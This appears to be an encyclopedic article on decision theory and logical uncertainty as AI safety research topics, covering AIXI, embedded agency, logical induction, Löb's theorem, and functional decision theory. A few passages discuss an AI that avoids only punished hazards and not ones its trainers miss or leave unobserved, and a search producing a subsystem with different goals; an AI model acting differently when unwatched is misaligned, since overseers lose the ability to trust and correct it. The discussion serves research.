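# Decision theory and logical uncertainty for advanced AI agents: the 2015 research priority and what came of it

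## What did the 2015 priorities ask for, and where do the standard tools fall short?

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose without knowing how its choice will turn out. Philosophers, statisticians and economists developed most of it for human choosers, and AI researchers later adopted it as their model of a well-designed machine. Logical uncertainty, a narrower subject, is uncertainty about what follows from facts one already has, such as the output of a program whose code one has read but not run. Both subjects entered AI safety research in the 2010s because an advanced machine differs from the textbook chooser. It has limited computing power, it is part of the world it reasons about, and other agents may be able to read its code and predict it, or run a copy.

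In 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, published an open letter calling for research to keep AI robust and beneficial, which more than 8,000 people signed. Its supporting document was *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2016), by Stuart Russell, Daniel Dewey and Max Tegmark, which *AI Magazine* had printed in 2015. Much of the document concerns near-term matters such as jobs, liability for self-driving cars and autonomous weapons. It covers decision theory and logical uncertainty in one paragraph, under the heading "Validity" in the half on long-term research.

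Validity differs from verification, which means proving a theorem of the form "if the environment meets these assumptions, the behaviour meets these requirements". A verified agent can still do harm if the requirements are wrong. Russell and his co-authors give the example of a robot vacuum cleaner told to clean up as much dirt as possible, which dumps its dirt out and collects it again. A verified agent can also do harm if the assumptions about its environment are false. The foundational problems are mostly of this second kind, because the standard account of rational choice makes assumptions of its own.

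The paragraph itself is mild. Logic, probability and decision theory, Russell and colleagues write, have yielded "significant insight", and many open problems remain whose solutions "may" make very capable systems more reliable and predictable. They do not call the tools inadequate. They give four example topics:

- reasoning and deciding with limited computing resources;
- taking account of correlations between an AI system's behaviour and that of its environment or of other agents;
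- how agents embedded in their environments should reason;
- uncertainty about the logical consequences of beliefs, or about the results of other deterministic computations.

They add that these topics appear "deeply linked". Three of the twelve works that the paragraph cites are technical reports from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small non-profit in Berkeley, California. There is one report for each topic except limited computation. MIRI researchers also co-wrote a fourth cited work, a paper on cooperation between programs that can read each other's code. For limited computation, the paragraph cites Eric Horvitz (1987) and Russell himself with Devika Subramanian (1995). Moshe Tennenholtz, a game theorist, had studied players who submit programs instead of moves, and Joseph Halpern and Rafael Pass had worked on decision-makers for whom thinking has a cost. So computer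 scientists and game theorists outside MIRI had worked on these problems before the letter.

### How probability and utility define an ideal agent

In the standard account, an agent assigns each possible state of the world a probability, which measures how likely the agent thinks it is, and each outcome a utility, which measures how good it is. The agent picks the act with the highest expected utility, the average of the utilities weighted by the probabilities. The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern gave the classic justification. As Nate Soares summarises it in *A Guide to MIRI's Research*, any agent whose preferences obey a few simple consistency axioms acts as if it had a utility function.

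Take a delivery robot that must cross a river. It can use a ford, which is quick but sometimes floods, or a bridge further off. Put a quick crossing at 10, getting stuck at −10 and the bridge at 4. If the ford floods one day in five, its expected utility is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−10) = 6, and the robot should use it. Now the robot's camera shows a wet bank. Suppose the bank is wet on 90 per cent of flood days and 30 per cent of other days. The conditional probability of a flood, given a wet bank, is the probability of both together divided by the probability of a wet bank:

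P(flood | wet) = P(flood and wet) / P(wet) = 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.24) ≈ 0.43

The ford is now worth only about 1.4, so the bridge is the better choice. On this account, learning is just repeated conditioning of this kind.

The robot got its possibilities and its starting probabilities from a designer. AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, removes the designer by considering every environment that a computer program could generate. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, states the rule in one line, which in outline reads:

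aₖ = arg max Σ … max Σ [rₖ + … + rₘ] Σ 2^(−ℓ(q))

The equation is easiest to read from right to left. Each q is a program that, given the agent's actions, would have produced exactly the observations and rewards received so far. Its weight halves with every extra bit of length ℓ, so a ten-bit program starts with 1,024 times the weight of a twenty-bit one. The square bracket is the total reward from the present step k to the last step m. The alternating sums and maxima cover every possible future, averaging over what the environment might do and taking the best action at each of the agent's turns. AIXI then performs the first action aₖ of the best plan.

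No machine can run AIXI, which Hutter describes as only "limit-computable". This means a program can produce a series of guesses that eventually settles on the right action, but can never determine when it has done so. Cruder approximations can run, and by 2011 one had learned to play tic-tac-toe, a simple poker game and Pac-Man from scratch.

AIXI is optimal in the sense that no other agent has a higher expected reward when averaged over all computable environments with these simplicity weights (*From AGI to ASI*, 2026). It does not earn the most reward in every individual environment. Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant of MIRI point out in *Embedded Agency* (2019) that this kind of optimality is close to being AIXI's definition. The weights also depend on program length, which varies with the universal machine that runs the programs. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015)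 shows that without further assumptions about that machine, AIXI has no guarantee of success even on simple classes of problem. A more serious problem is what AIXI assumes about the agent.

### Knowing everything that follows

Suppose the robot also carries a program that computes the water level exactly from yesterday's rainfall. It has the rainfall figures but has not run the program. Standard probability theory no longer allows its 0.43, because the program's output follows from what the robot knows, and the theory gives every logical consequence of what a reasoner knows a probability of 1. This assumption is called logical omniscience.

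*Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Benya Fallenstein, 2014) uses a different example, in which a ball goes into a box and a complicated contraption carries it to one of two chutes. A reasoner may be unsure which chute the ball will come out of because it does not know which contraption is inside. Probability theory handles that kind of uncertainty well. It does not account for a reasoner that has the full blueprint but may be just as unsure because it has not had time to work out what the gears will do. An agent is in this second position whenever it considers what a plan will lead to or what a piece of software will do.

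Bounded optimality is an older answer to limited computation, and the 2015 priorities cite Horvitz and Russell for it. It means choosing the best program that a given machine can run in a given class of environments, rather than the best act. In the river example, running the water-level program would let the robot use the ford whenever it is clear and the bridge otherwise. This raises its expected utility on a wet-bank day from 4 to about 7.4, before accounting for the delay. If the delay lowers expected utility by more than about 3.4, the best program for that robot skips the calculation and takes the bridge.

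This is a sound standard for an engineer comparing designs. It does little for a reasoner in the middle of a calculation, because it does not specify what probability to assign to a flood while the water-level program is still running. Ranking the programs also requires knowing how each would perform, which is itself a logical question and often a hard one. MIRI's later work on logical induction directly addressed the problem of assigning such probabilities.

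### Standing outside the world

Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, describe the original AIXI as a "Cartesian dualist", after Descartes's separation of mind from matter. AIXI interacts with its environment the way a person plays a video game, pressing buttons and watching a screen, while nothing in the game can reach the player's brain. But an embedded agent is part of the world it reasons about, and its computation takes place inside that world.

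AIXI's hypotheses are programs that take in actions and output observations and rewards. A hypothesis may well describe a world in which the screen goes dark or the rewards fall to zero, but none describes a world in which an event alters the calculation that selects the actions. This is because the formula is built on the assumption that the same maximisation will choose every action up to step m. An AIXI agent in a robot body, with its computer in the head, could not represent the destruction of that computer. *Anvil Problem* quotes MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky, who concluded that AIXI would sooner or later "drop an anvil on [its own head] just to see what happens".

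In *The Problem with AIXI*, a dialogue between a critic and a fictional defender, the defender argues that engineers could lower the reward a little each time the robot starts to lift the anvil, and that AIXI, an extremely good predictor, would generalise from this to other dangers. The critic replies that AIXI would learn what its trainers punish, so it would have no reason to hold back when they fail to notice a hazard or have left the room. That seems right as far as it goes, but it is an argument about what the formalism can represent, and nobody has observed such an accident. The obvious repair is to have AIXI predict its own actions by the same laws as everything else. According to Wyeth and Hutter, researchers had usually assumed, without proof, that this fails.

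Extra computing power would not help. AIXI is uncomputable and all its hypotheses are computable, so a world that contains a second AIXI is not among them. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) concludes that theorems that assume the true environment is among the hypotheses no longer apply. The computable variant AIXItl, which caps the length and running time of the programs it considers, has the same problem on a smaller scale because it far exceeds its own cap.

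### Changing the act and nothing else

The robot compares the ford with the bridge by imagining that it takes each one while the river stays the same. Soares uses a few lines of code to show what goes wrong when the agent is part of the world it imagines. A program called the universe contains an agent that can choose One, Two or Three, which lead to a low, a medium and a high payoff. The agent's map wrongly shows Two leading to the high payoff, so the agent returns Two and gets the medium payoff.

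The universe is a deterministic program and the agent is a deterministic part of it, so the agent returns Two on every run. An onlooker who wants to say that Three would have been better must first define what "would happen" if the agent returned Three. Conditional probability does not provide that definition, because anyone who knows the code gives Three a probability of zero, and the formula from the river example then divides zero by zero.

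The onlooker can edit the agent's line and run the program again, which works in this universe because nothing else depends on that line. If the universe also contained a copy of the agent, or another program that had predicted it, the onlooker would have to decide whether to change those as well. That decision is central to Newcomb's problem and to the functional decision theory that MIRI later proposed. Demski and Garrabrant add that the agent cannot do the editing for itself. Someone who writes down a decision problem has already divided the world into the agent and an environment with a place for the agent's choice, and most of the difficulty lies in making that division.

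### Why MIRI put theory first

MIRI turned these problems into a research programme in an agenda by Soares and Fallenstein, with six supporting papers, most of them dated 2015. MIRI's name for the field, agent foundations, is still used. The field seeks mathematical accounts of agency, reasoning and choice for use in aligning AI with human interests. The agenda is more demanding than the 2015 priorities. Soares and Fallenstein argue that when a system may be cleverer than its makers, it is not enough that it seems to work, and its makers also need to know exactly what problem it is meant to solve.

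The main argument is an analogy with chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no mere machine could play the game, because no move necessarily follows from the position on the board. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an idealised player that searches the whole tree of moves and replies and works backwards from the end. No computer can complete that search, but practical chess programs approximate it, and the authors argue that without Shannon's description one could hardly justify confidence in any shortcut. They wanted a similar description for general intelligence.

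MIRI chose problems that looked tractable, that few people were working on, that mattered specifically for making systems safe, and that nobody could safely hand over to an AI. It conceded that practice has often come before theory, and that ordinary, flawed causal reasoning might be good enough to build a smarter-than-human machine, but it argued that such a machine would be unlikely to be safe. The analogy with chess supports this claim only if real AI systems turn out to approximate some ideal agent, as chess programs approximate Shannon's search. Critics would challenge that premise before MIRI itself changed course.

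The Future of Life Institute's *The Landscape of AI Safety and Beneficence Research* (2017), which draws heavily on MIRI's agenda, also lists logical uncertainty, the theory of counterfactuals and bounded rationality under "Foundations".

### The four problem groups of "Embedded Agency"

Demski and Garrabrant later reorganized the agenda around the question of how there can be a theory of agents that are part of their world. They divided the problems into four groups and warned that the groups overlap.

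*Decision theory* is about how an agent should choose when there is no function from acts to outcomes to maximise, and its own act is one more fact about the world.

*Embedded world-models* is about forming beliefs with a mind smaller than the world. A Bayesian reasoner starts with a set of complete hypotheses and discards those that the evidence rules out, but an embedded agent cannot hold even one complete hypothesis. If the true hypothesis is not in the set, beliefs may swing back and forth forever. An agent's beliefs can also change the world they describe, as when a construction crew sees a forecast of where its road will run and tries to prove it wrong. Logical uncertainty belongs to this group of problems.

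*Robust delegation* concerns an agent that builds a successor more capable than itself, or becomes more capable by learning. For example, a traveller can plan a route through an unfamiliar city without planning each step, trusting their later self to work out the steps. Justifying this kind of trust formally is hard, partly because of the Löbian obstacle, which prevents a consistent formal reasoner from proving that reasoners like itself are trustworthy. Getting an AI to pursue human goals is also a robust delegation problem, in which people are the weaker party and must delegate to the AI.

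*Subsystem alignment* deals with conflict inside a single agent. A house-building system might assign the stairs to a subsystem that optimizes only the stairs. A search for good solutions might also produce, by accident, a program that pursues different goals. Demski and Garrabrant's real-life example is evolution, which selects for reproduction but has produced people who want many other things.

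Limited computation, which came first on the 2015 list, has no group of its own because it is part of all four. The purpose had also changed. Demski and Garrabrant worry that people think about agency with the wrong basic concepts, and that engineers may build very powerful systems while still relying on those concepts. They do not predict that real AI systems will fail because they are "bad at counterfactuals".

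## How can a reasoner assign probabilities to mathematical claims it has not proved?

Logical uncertainty was the last of the four topics on the 2015 list, and the digits of pi give the simplest example. A short program can determine whether the 87,653rd digit is a 7. Someone who has not run the program might sensibly assign a probability of one in ten, but standard probability theory rules that answer out. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen et al., 2016) derives the problem from a single law.

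Write φ for "the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7", and suppose that φ is true. Then φ is a theorem of arithmetic, because the steps of the computation amount to a proof. Any statement at all implies a theorem, so "1 + 1 = 2 implies φ" is a theorem too. By the laws of probability, if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. Therefore:

1 = P(1 + 1 = 2) ≤ P(φ)

If the digit is not a 7, the same argument applied to "not φ" gives φ a probability of 0, so a probability of one in ten is wrong in either case.

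The usual defence of the probability laws is that anyone who breaks them is open to a "Dutch book", a set of bets that loses money however things turn out. The philosopher Ellery Eells pointed out in 1990 that a bookmaker can build such a set just by knowing one logical fact that the customer does not, so by this standard everyone who has not worked out the digit is irrational.

The statistician I. J. Good saw the problem in 1950 and proposed a weaker kind of consistency for limited reasoners. In 1964 Haim Gaifman defined consistency for probabilities over all the sentences of a formal language. Ian Hacking suggested in 1967 that the law about implication should bind a reasoner only once it has proved the implication, which leaves open what to believe before then. In 2013 Hutter and several co-authors defined an attractive set of starting probabilities for logical sentences, but Will Sawin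 and Abram Demski showed the same year that no program can even approximate it.

Their result covers more than that one proposal. One might want beliefs that are at least weakly consistent, are never certain about a claim that has no proof or disproof, and approach certainty in a true general law as the reasoner checks more of its instances. No computable procedure can approach beliefs with all three properties. Garrabrant and his co-authors, all then at MIRI, gave up the third.

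A procedure that eventually assigns the right probabilities is easy to write. It gives every sentence a probability of 0, searches for proofs, and changes a sentence's probability to 1 when it proves that sentence. This is correct in the limit, but it doesn't help a robot whose water-level program is still running. Assigning reasonable probabilities before finding a proof is much harder.

### Beliefs as prices

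Logical induction treats a reasoner's probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 70 cents means a probability of 70 per cent. The reasoner posts new prices each day and has to buy and sell at those prices.

A slow "deductive process" runs alongside the market and publishes a growing list of theorems. By day n, for example, it might have published every theorem of Peano arithmetic (the standard axioms for the whole numbers) that has a proof of at most n characters. The reasoner's task is to assign good probabilities to claims before this process proves or disproves them.

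Programs called traders buy and sell in this market. Each day, a trader places orders based on all the prices so far. It must be efficiently computable, meaning that the time needed to compute its strategy for day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n. Its orders must also vary continuously with the prices. For example, a trader may gradually buy less of a sentence as the price rises towards 40 cents, but it may not jump from buying to selling at that price.

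Garrabrant and colleagues decide whether a trader has beaten the market by valuing its holdings in every "world" that remains plausible. A world labels each sentence true or false, and it is plausible on day n if it respects the rules for "and", "or" and "not" and agrees with the theorems published by then. A trader *exploits* the market if its net worth, taken over all days and all plausible worlds, never falls below some fixed amount but can rise without limit. A *logical inductor* is a market that no efficiently computable trader exploits.

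Suppose the market always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents, and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof appears on day 31, the most the trader could plausibly have lost before then is $15. From then on, every share it has bought is certainly worth $1, and it gains another 50 cents each day forever. The trader exploits the market because its gains grow without limit while its possible losses are bounded. A gambler who stakes ten times as much on each new round may also win without limit, but this does not count as exploitation because the gambler's possible losses are unlimited too.

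A trader can profit without knowing which sentences are true. Suppose arithmetic proves "φ or ψ" but can prove neither φ nor ψ alone. A trader that buys ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten of ψ at 30 cents spends $5. Once "φ or ψ" is proved, those shares are worth at least $10 in every plausible world. Most methods for pooling expert advice require each expert to make its own predictions, but in this scheme a very simple program can contribute by detecting one kind of inconsistency in the prices that result from the other traders' bets.

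The logical induction criterion is a weaker version of the Dutch book test. It requires only that no bookmaker with limited computing time can make the reasoner's losses grow without limit.

### Why a hard digit should cost ten cents

Garrabrant and colleagues illustrate the criterion with the digits of pi at positions given by the Ackermann function, which grows extremely fast. The first three positions are 3, 7 and 61, and the fourth is far too large to write out in full. They don't use the nth digit itself because a program can compute it in time that grows as a modest power of n, so a trader could compute it too.

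Suppose that about a tenth of these digits are 7s, and that no efficient rule picks out digits that are 7 more often or less often than that. If the market charges 15 cents for a share in each claim that a digit is a 7, a trader that sells one share for each of 1,000 digits takes in $150. It later pays $1 on about 100 of them, for a profit of about $50. The trader can keep adding to this profit for as long as the market overprices the claims.

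The seller must also limit its losses. The trader in the proof never has more than one share's worth of unsettled bets, and it waits for the deductive process to settle old claims before it trades again. It can lose only a finite amount to an early run of 7s, because the frequency of 7s eventually settles at a tenth. The seller can therefore exploit any market that infinitely often prices these claims above 10 cents by some fixed margin. A buyer can exploit prices that are too low in the same way, so prices must approach 10 cents if the market is not to be exploitable.

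The waits in this argument would last many times longer than the universe, and the definition of exploitation doesn't limit how long a trader can wait. This causes no problem in a proof about infinite sequences, but it matters a great deal for what the theorem guarantees about a real machine.

### Building a market that no trader can beat

It is not obvious that any program can meet the criterion, because there are infinitely many traders and the prices have to allow for trades that depend on those prices. The construction deals with these two difficulties in turn.

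The construction starts by listing every efficiently computable trader, with one copy for each whole-number budget, because nobody knows in advance how large a budget a successful trader needs. It scales down a copy's orders whenever they could take its losses past its budget in a plausible world.

All these copies then merge into one "trading firm". The kth trader with budget b gets the weight 2^(−k−b) and joins only on day k, which keeps each day's calculation finite. With these weights, the firm can never lose more than $2. If any single trader could exploit the market, the firm could too, because its share of that trader's unlimited winnings would outweigh a loss of at most $2 on everything else. The market therefore only needs prices that the firm cannot exploit.

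The last step is to find prices at which the firm cannot profit. Suppose a rule raises the price of each sentence by the number of shares the firm would buy and lowers it by the number it would sell, keeping every price between $0 and $1. The firm's orders vary continuously with prices, so the rule is continuous too, and Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees a set of prices that the rule leaves unchanged. At those prices, the firm buys shares only in sentences priced at $1 and sells shares only in those priced at $0, and neither trade can make a profit.

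Suppose only two traders in the firm trade on a given sentence. At price p, the first orders 0.6 − p shares and the second, which has half the weight, orders ½(0.3 − p), where a negative order is a sale. The orders cancel at p = 0.5, the weighted average of the traders' break-even prices, 0.6 and 0.3.

A computer cannot always find the fixed point exactly, so the algorithm searches through lists of fractions until it finds prices at which the firm gains at most 2^(−n) dollars on day n. The firm's total winnings therefore stay below $1, so it does not exploit the market. It follows that no efficiently computable trader does either.

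### What follows from the criterion

Garrabrant and colleagues collected a list of properties that earlier writers had asked of a good reasoner. They designed their algorithm to satisfy two of these, being computable and hard to exploit, and proved that ten others follow. Most of the proofs work by describing a trader that would get rich if the property failed.

Each price converges, because otherwise a trader could profit forever by buying low and selling high. The final prices form a consistent set of probabilities, with 1 for every theorem and 0 for every contradiction. A sentence that the axioms neither prove nor refute gets a probability strictly between 0 and 1. When the sentences describe observations, these probabilities predict at least as well, up to a constant factor, as the kind of simplicity-weighted mixture of programs that AIXI uses.

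The guarantees about timing matter more, since the useless proof-searching procedure also gets theorems right eventually. Suppose a slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but nobody can prove this for all inputs at once. Running the program on a particular input n proves the claim for that input, however long the run takes. A logical inductor learns to price the nth claim near $1 by day n, even if the run would take far longer. It also learns to make the prices of "outputs 0", "outputs 1" and "outputs 2" add up to about $1. "Logical Induction" compares this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who could come to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after checking enough of the earlier ones.

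Suppose a logical inductor assigns a probability near 80 per cent to infinitely many claims in a sequence. If the proportion of those claims that are true converges, it converges to about 80 per cent, so the inductor is well calibrated. But the proportion may never converge. A single unpredictable digit could decide the truth of the next billion claims, and a reasoner that rightly gave each of them a probability of 50 per cent would look badly calibrated when they all turned out true or all turned out false.

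A logical inductor can also price sentences about its own prices, even seemingly paradoxical ones. For example, a sentence χ could be true exactly when its own price on day n is below 80 cents. If the price is 60 cents, χ is true and a share is worth $1, so traders buy. If the price is 90 cents, χ is false and a share is worthless, so traders sell. If traders could switch from buying to selling at exactly 80 cents, no price would be stable.

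Continuity removes the problem because each trader's orders have to change smoothly with the price, passing through zero between buying and selling, so there is a price at which buying and selling balance. As the days go by, the prices of such sentences converge to 80 cents, getting so close that no efficient trader can tell which side they are on, and the sentences look about 80 per cent likely to be true.

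### Löb's theorem and trust in one's future self

Trusting one's own later conclusions is harder in ordinary logic. Let T be a theory such as Peano arithmetic, and write □φ for "T proves φ". One might hope that T could prove □φ → φ for every φ, or "if I prove it, it is true". Löb's theorem, which Martin Löb published in 1955, shows how little of this is possible:

If T proves □φ → φ, then T proves φ.

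The theorem follows quickly from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, by which no consistent theory of this kind can prove its own consistency. Suppose T proves □φ → φ. Adding "not φ" to its axioms gives a larger theory, which proves that T does not prove φ. T would prove φ if the larger theory were inconsistent, so the larger theory also proves its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem it is therefore inconsistent, which means T proves φ.

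The Löbian obstacle arises when a machine designs its own successor. Suppose the successor acts only after proving that the action is safe. The designer would like to conclude that everything the successor does is safe. If both machines reason in the same formal theory T, the designer must get from "T proves that this action is safe" to "this action is safe". By Löb's theorem, it can do so only for actions it can already prove safe itself. Checking every action in advance would defeat the purpose of building a more capable successor. The designer could use a stronger theory that can prove the successor's theory sound, but then each generation would have to reason in a weaker theory than the last.

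Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, replace proof with high confidence. They show that logical inductors satisfy, roughly:

P_now(φ | P_later(φ) > p) ≳ p

If a logical inductor supposes that it will later give φ a probability above 95 per cent, then under that supposition it gives φ a probability of at least about 95 per cent, even if it currently thinks φ unlikely. The exact theorem blurs the 95 per cent cutoff slightly because of sentences like χ. A reasoner that knew its later price for χ would be above 80 cents would know that χ was false, so it should not adopt that price as its own probability.

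This only partly overcomes the obstacle, and only for beliefs. The condition compares a reasoner with later versions of itself, which run the same algorithm on the same stream of theorems. Someone designing a new machine has to trust a different algorithm, and has to trust its actions as well as its beliefs. High confidence is also weaker than proof. A logical inductor over Peano arithmetic never becomes certain that arithmetic is consistent, though it does come to expect that no contradiction will appear in proofs of any length it can compute.

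### What the theorems do not promise

Garrabrant and colleagues describe their algorithm as "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". Its guarantees hold only in the limit, or after some finite time that nobody can usefully bound. They prove that a logical inductor is still a logical inductor if every price is set to zero on day 23, and the same holds for any finite number of days. No finite record of prices could therefore show that a reasoner fails the criterion.

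Better analysis cannot entirely remove the uncertainty about timing. Suppose a program could calculate, for every sentence and every margin, a day after which the sentence's price would stay within that margin of $1 if the sentence were a theorem. One could then test any sentence by searching for a proof while checking whether its price was ever outside a margin after the day calculated for that margin. The search would eventually find a proof of any theorem. The price of a sentence that is not a theorem settles below $1, so the check would eventually find it outside some margin. This procedure would decide which sentences are provable, which Alan Turing's work on the halting problem shows to be impossible.

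Garrabrant and colleagues open their introduction with conjectures that had good evidence but no proof, starting with the Riemann hypothesis, a claim about the distribution of prime numbers. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that on 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge announced a proof found with the AI model Claude. The proof was 17 million lines long in the proof-checking language Lean, and independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day. A logical inductor whose deductive process covered that proof would eventually have to assign the hypothesis a probability close to 1, but the criterion would have allowed any probability on 19 November.

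That gap matters because most decisions depend on a single claim at a particular time. The robot at the river needs a probability for one run of its water-level program before it chooses a crossing. If a logical inductor had seen a long series of similar runs and found no shortcut, its probability would tend towards the frequency of floods on similar days. That would be a sensible estimate, but the theory does not determine how long the series must be.

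The algorithm also wastes computation by searching for prices by brute force and considering ever more traders and sentences, whether or not anyone needs to know about them. In 1967 the statistician Leonard Savage asked for a theory that accounted for the time and effort that thinking takes. Logical induction does not provide one, because it has no way to choose what to compute next. Horvitz and Russell studied this choice in older work on limited computation, and the two lines of research remain largely separate.

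Garrabrant and his co-authors compare their algorithm with Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction, the uncomputable ideal on which AIXI rests. Solomonoff's scheme of combining many predictors, with more weight on accurate and simple ones, resembles methods now common in statistics and machine learning. Garrabrant's team hopes that logical induction will lead to practical methods in a similar way, and that engineers will find it easier to make a system reliable if they can relate its shortcuts to an ideal that behaves well. The theorems establish that such an ideal exists for reasoning about logic, but not that any system in use comes close to it.

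One property on Garrabrant and colleagues' list, having good beliefs about what would follow if a false mathematical claim were true, bears directly on how an agent chooses. Mathematicians can give sensible answers about what would follow if Fermat's last theorem were false, although in formal logic anything follows from a contradiction. A deterministic agent faces the same kind of question whenever it considers an act that its program will not choose. Garrabrant and colleagues say it is unclear whether logical inductors have good beliefs about such cases.

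## What should an agent choose when others can predict or copy it?

An agent's assumptions about the acts it will not choose matter in practice when someone has already predicted its choice. Philosophers have argued over one such case, Newcomb's problem, since Robert Nozick published it in 1969. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take both boxes or only the opaque one. Before the agent chooses, a predictor who is right 99 per cent of the time predicts the choice. She puts the $1,000,000 in the opaque box if she expects the agent to take only that box, and otherwise leaves it empty.

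### Evidence and causes

An agent that follows evidential decision theory (EDT) chooses the act that would be the best news to learn it had done. It works out the value of each act by ordinary conditional probability:

One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000

Two boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

So an EDT agent takes one box. An agent that follows causal decision theory (CDT) chooses the act with the best effects, and nothing it does now can change what is in the opaque box. If p is the probability that the box is full, taking one box has an expected value of $1,000,000 × p and taking both is worth $1,000 more, so taking both is better whatever p is. This is called the dominance argument. The theories disagree even when the predictor is barely better than chance, because with these amounts EDT favours one box once the predictor is right more than 50.05 per cent of the time.

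In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) use the same sums in a prisoner's dilemma against an exact psychological copy. Each player gets $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. A CDT agent defects, because defecting earns an extra $1,000 whatever the copy does. The copy reasons the same way and also defects, so each gets $1,000. Two EDT agents cooperate and get $1,000,000 each.

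The standard objection to EDT is the smoking lesion problem. In an imaginary world, smoking does not cause cancer, but a lesion causes both a love of smoking and, 99 per cent of the time, a fatal cancer. Only 1 per cent of people without the lesion get the cancer. If smoking is worth $1,000 to an agent and avoiding cancer is worth $1,000,000, the expected-value calculation is the same as in Newcomb's problem. An EDT agent therefore gives up smoking because smoking would be evidence of the lesion, even though its choice cannot affect whether it has the lesion. Eells replied that an agent who notices its own craving already has that evidence, so smoking adds none. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves advise philosophers to abandon the example, since in a population of EDT agents nobody would smoke and the correlation would vanish.

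They prefer a case to which Eells's reply does not apply. A homeowner hears a rumour that the house has termites, which would cost $1,000,000. An honest predictor finds out whether the rumour is true and sends a letter only if one of two things holds: there are no termites and the owner will pay the predictor $1,000 after reading it, or there are termites and the owner will not pay. An EDT agent pays because, once the letter has come, paying proves that there are no termites. But the payment does not affect whether the house has termites, and the predictor can collect $1,000 from such an agent whenever it has none.

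### Choosing the output of a procedure

Functional decision theory (FDT) is Yudkowsky and Soares's attempt to avoid both kinds of loss. All three theories pick the act a with the highest expected value V, but they differ in what the agent supposes when it considers a:

EDT: arg max E(V | Act = a, Obs = x)

CDT: arg max E(V | do(Act = a), Obs = x)

FDT: arg max E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a))

The "do" operator, from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, sets one variable in a graph, recalculates everything downstream of it and leaves the rest alone. A CDT agent uses it to set its own physical act, while an FDT agent uses it to set the output of its decision procedure, a mathematical function of its beliefs P, graph G and observations x. The agent's act depends on that output, and so do the act of an exact copy and the forecast of anyone with an accurate model of the procedure. Yudkowsky and Soares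 compare this to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, which give the same answer to 6288 + 1048 although neither affects the other.

An FDT agent therefore takes one box, expecting $990,000, and cooperates with its copy. It also smokes, because the lesion does not depend on the output of the agent's decision procedure.

FDT gives a different answer from CDT and EDT in Parfit's hitchhiker, a problem named after the philosopher Derek Parfit. An agent is dying in the desert. A driver will take it to the city only if she believes its promise to pay her $1,000 on arrival, and she detects lies with 99 per cent accuracy. Death would cost the agent the equivalent of $1,000,000. Once in the city, a CDT or EDT agent has no reason to pay, so it cannot honestly promise to, and the driver nearly always leaves it behind. An FDT agent pays because it reasons that if its procedure returned "refuse"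 on arrival, the driver would usually have seen the refusal coming. On average, an agent that pays loses $10,990, compared with $990,000 for one that refuses.

| Case | EDT | CDT | FDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | one box | two boxes | one box |
| Dilemma with a copy | cooperate | defect | cooperate |
| Smoking lesion | refrain | smoke | smoke |
| Termite letter | pay | refuse | refuse |
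| Hitchhiker, once in the city | refuse | refuse | pay |

The hitchhiker pays because an FDT agent does not use an observation to rule out possibilities, only to select which output to set. Wei Dai, a computer engineer, had proposed a similar idea in 2009 as updateless decision theory. Dai's agent picks a policy, a rule from observations to acts, and judges it by the probabilities the agent held before observing anything. *Cheating Death in Damascus* describes FDT as a generalisation of Dai's theory. FDT adds an explicit graph of what depends on the agent's procedure.

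### Cooperation by proof

Such reasoning can be made exact for programs that can read each other's code. The simplest cooperative program cooperates only with programs whose code is identical to its own. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that this is fragile, because adding one comment to a copy's code makes the original defect against it. Simulating the opponent does not work either, because each program would have to simulate the other simulating it, without end.

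In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) analysed FairBot, a program that cooperates if it can prove in Peano arithmetic that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. If Peano arithmetic proves only true statements, FairBot is *unexploitable*, meaning it never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

When two FairBots meet, each is waiting for a proof about the other, so mutual defection looks as consistent as mutual cooperation. Löb's theorem, which stood in the way of a reasoner's trust in its successors, settles the matter. Let A mean "the first FairBot cooperates" and B mean "the second cooperates". Their code guarantees that

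□A → B and □B → A

A proof of "A and B" yields a proof of each part, so

□(A and B) → (A and B)

By Löb's theorem, arithmetic proves "A and B". Both programs find the proof and cooperate, even if their programmers used different languages.

FairBot also cooperates with a program that cooperates with everyone, although it would score higher by defecting. Barasz and colleagues' PrudentBot defects in this case because, before cooperating, it also requires a proof that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot still can't be exploited, and it cooperates with itself and with FairBot.

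These programs are very inefficient, though versions that search only for proofs up to some length still cooperate if the limit is high enough. Barasz and colleagues also found obstacles to defining a best program of this kind. The guarantees hold only if the code each program reads is the code the other runs.

### Bombs and blackmail

FDT has met strong resistance from academic philosophers. Wolfgang Schwarz refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a journal that rejected it, and he later published his criticisms as *On Functional Decision Theory*. William MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* contains the best-known counterexample.

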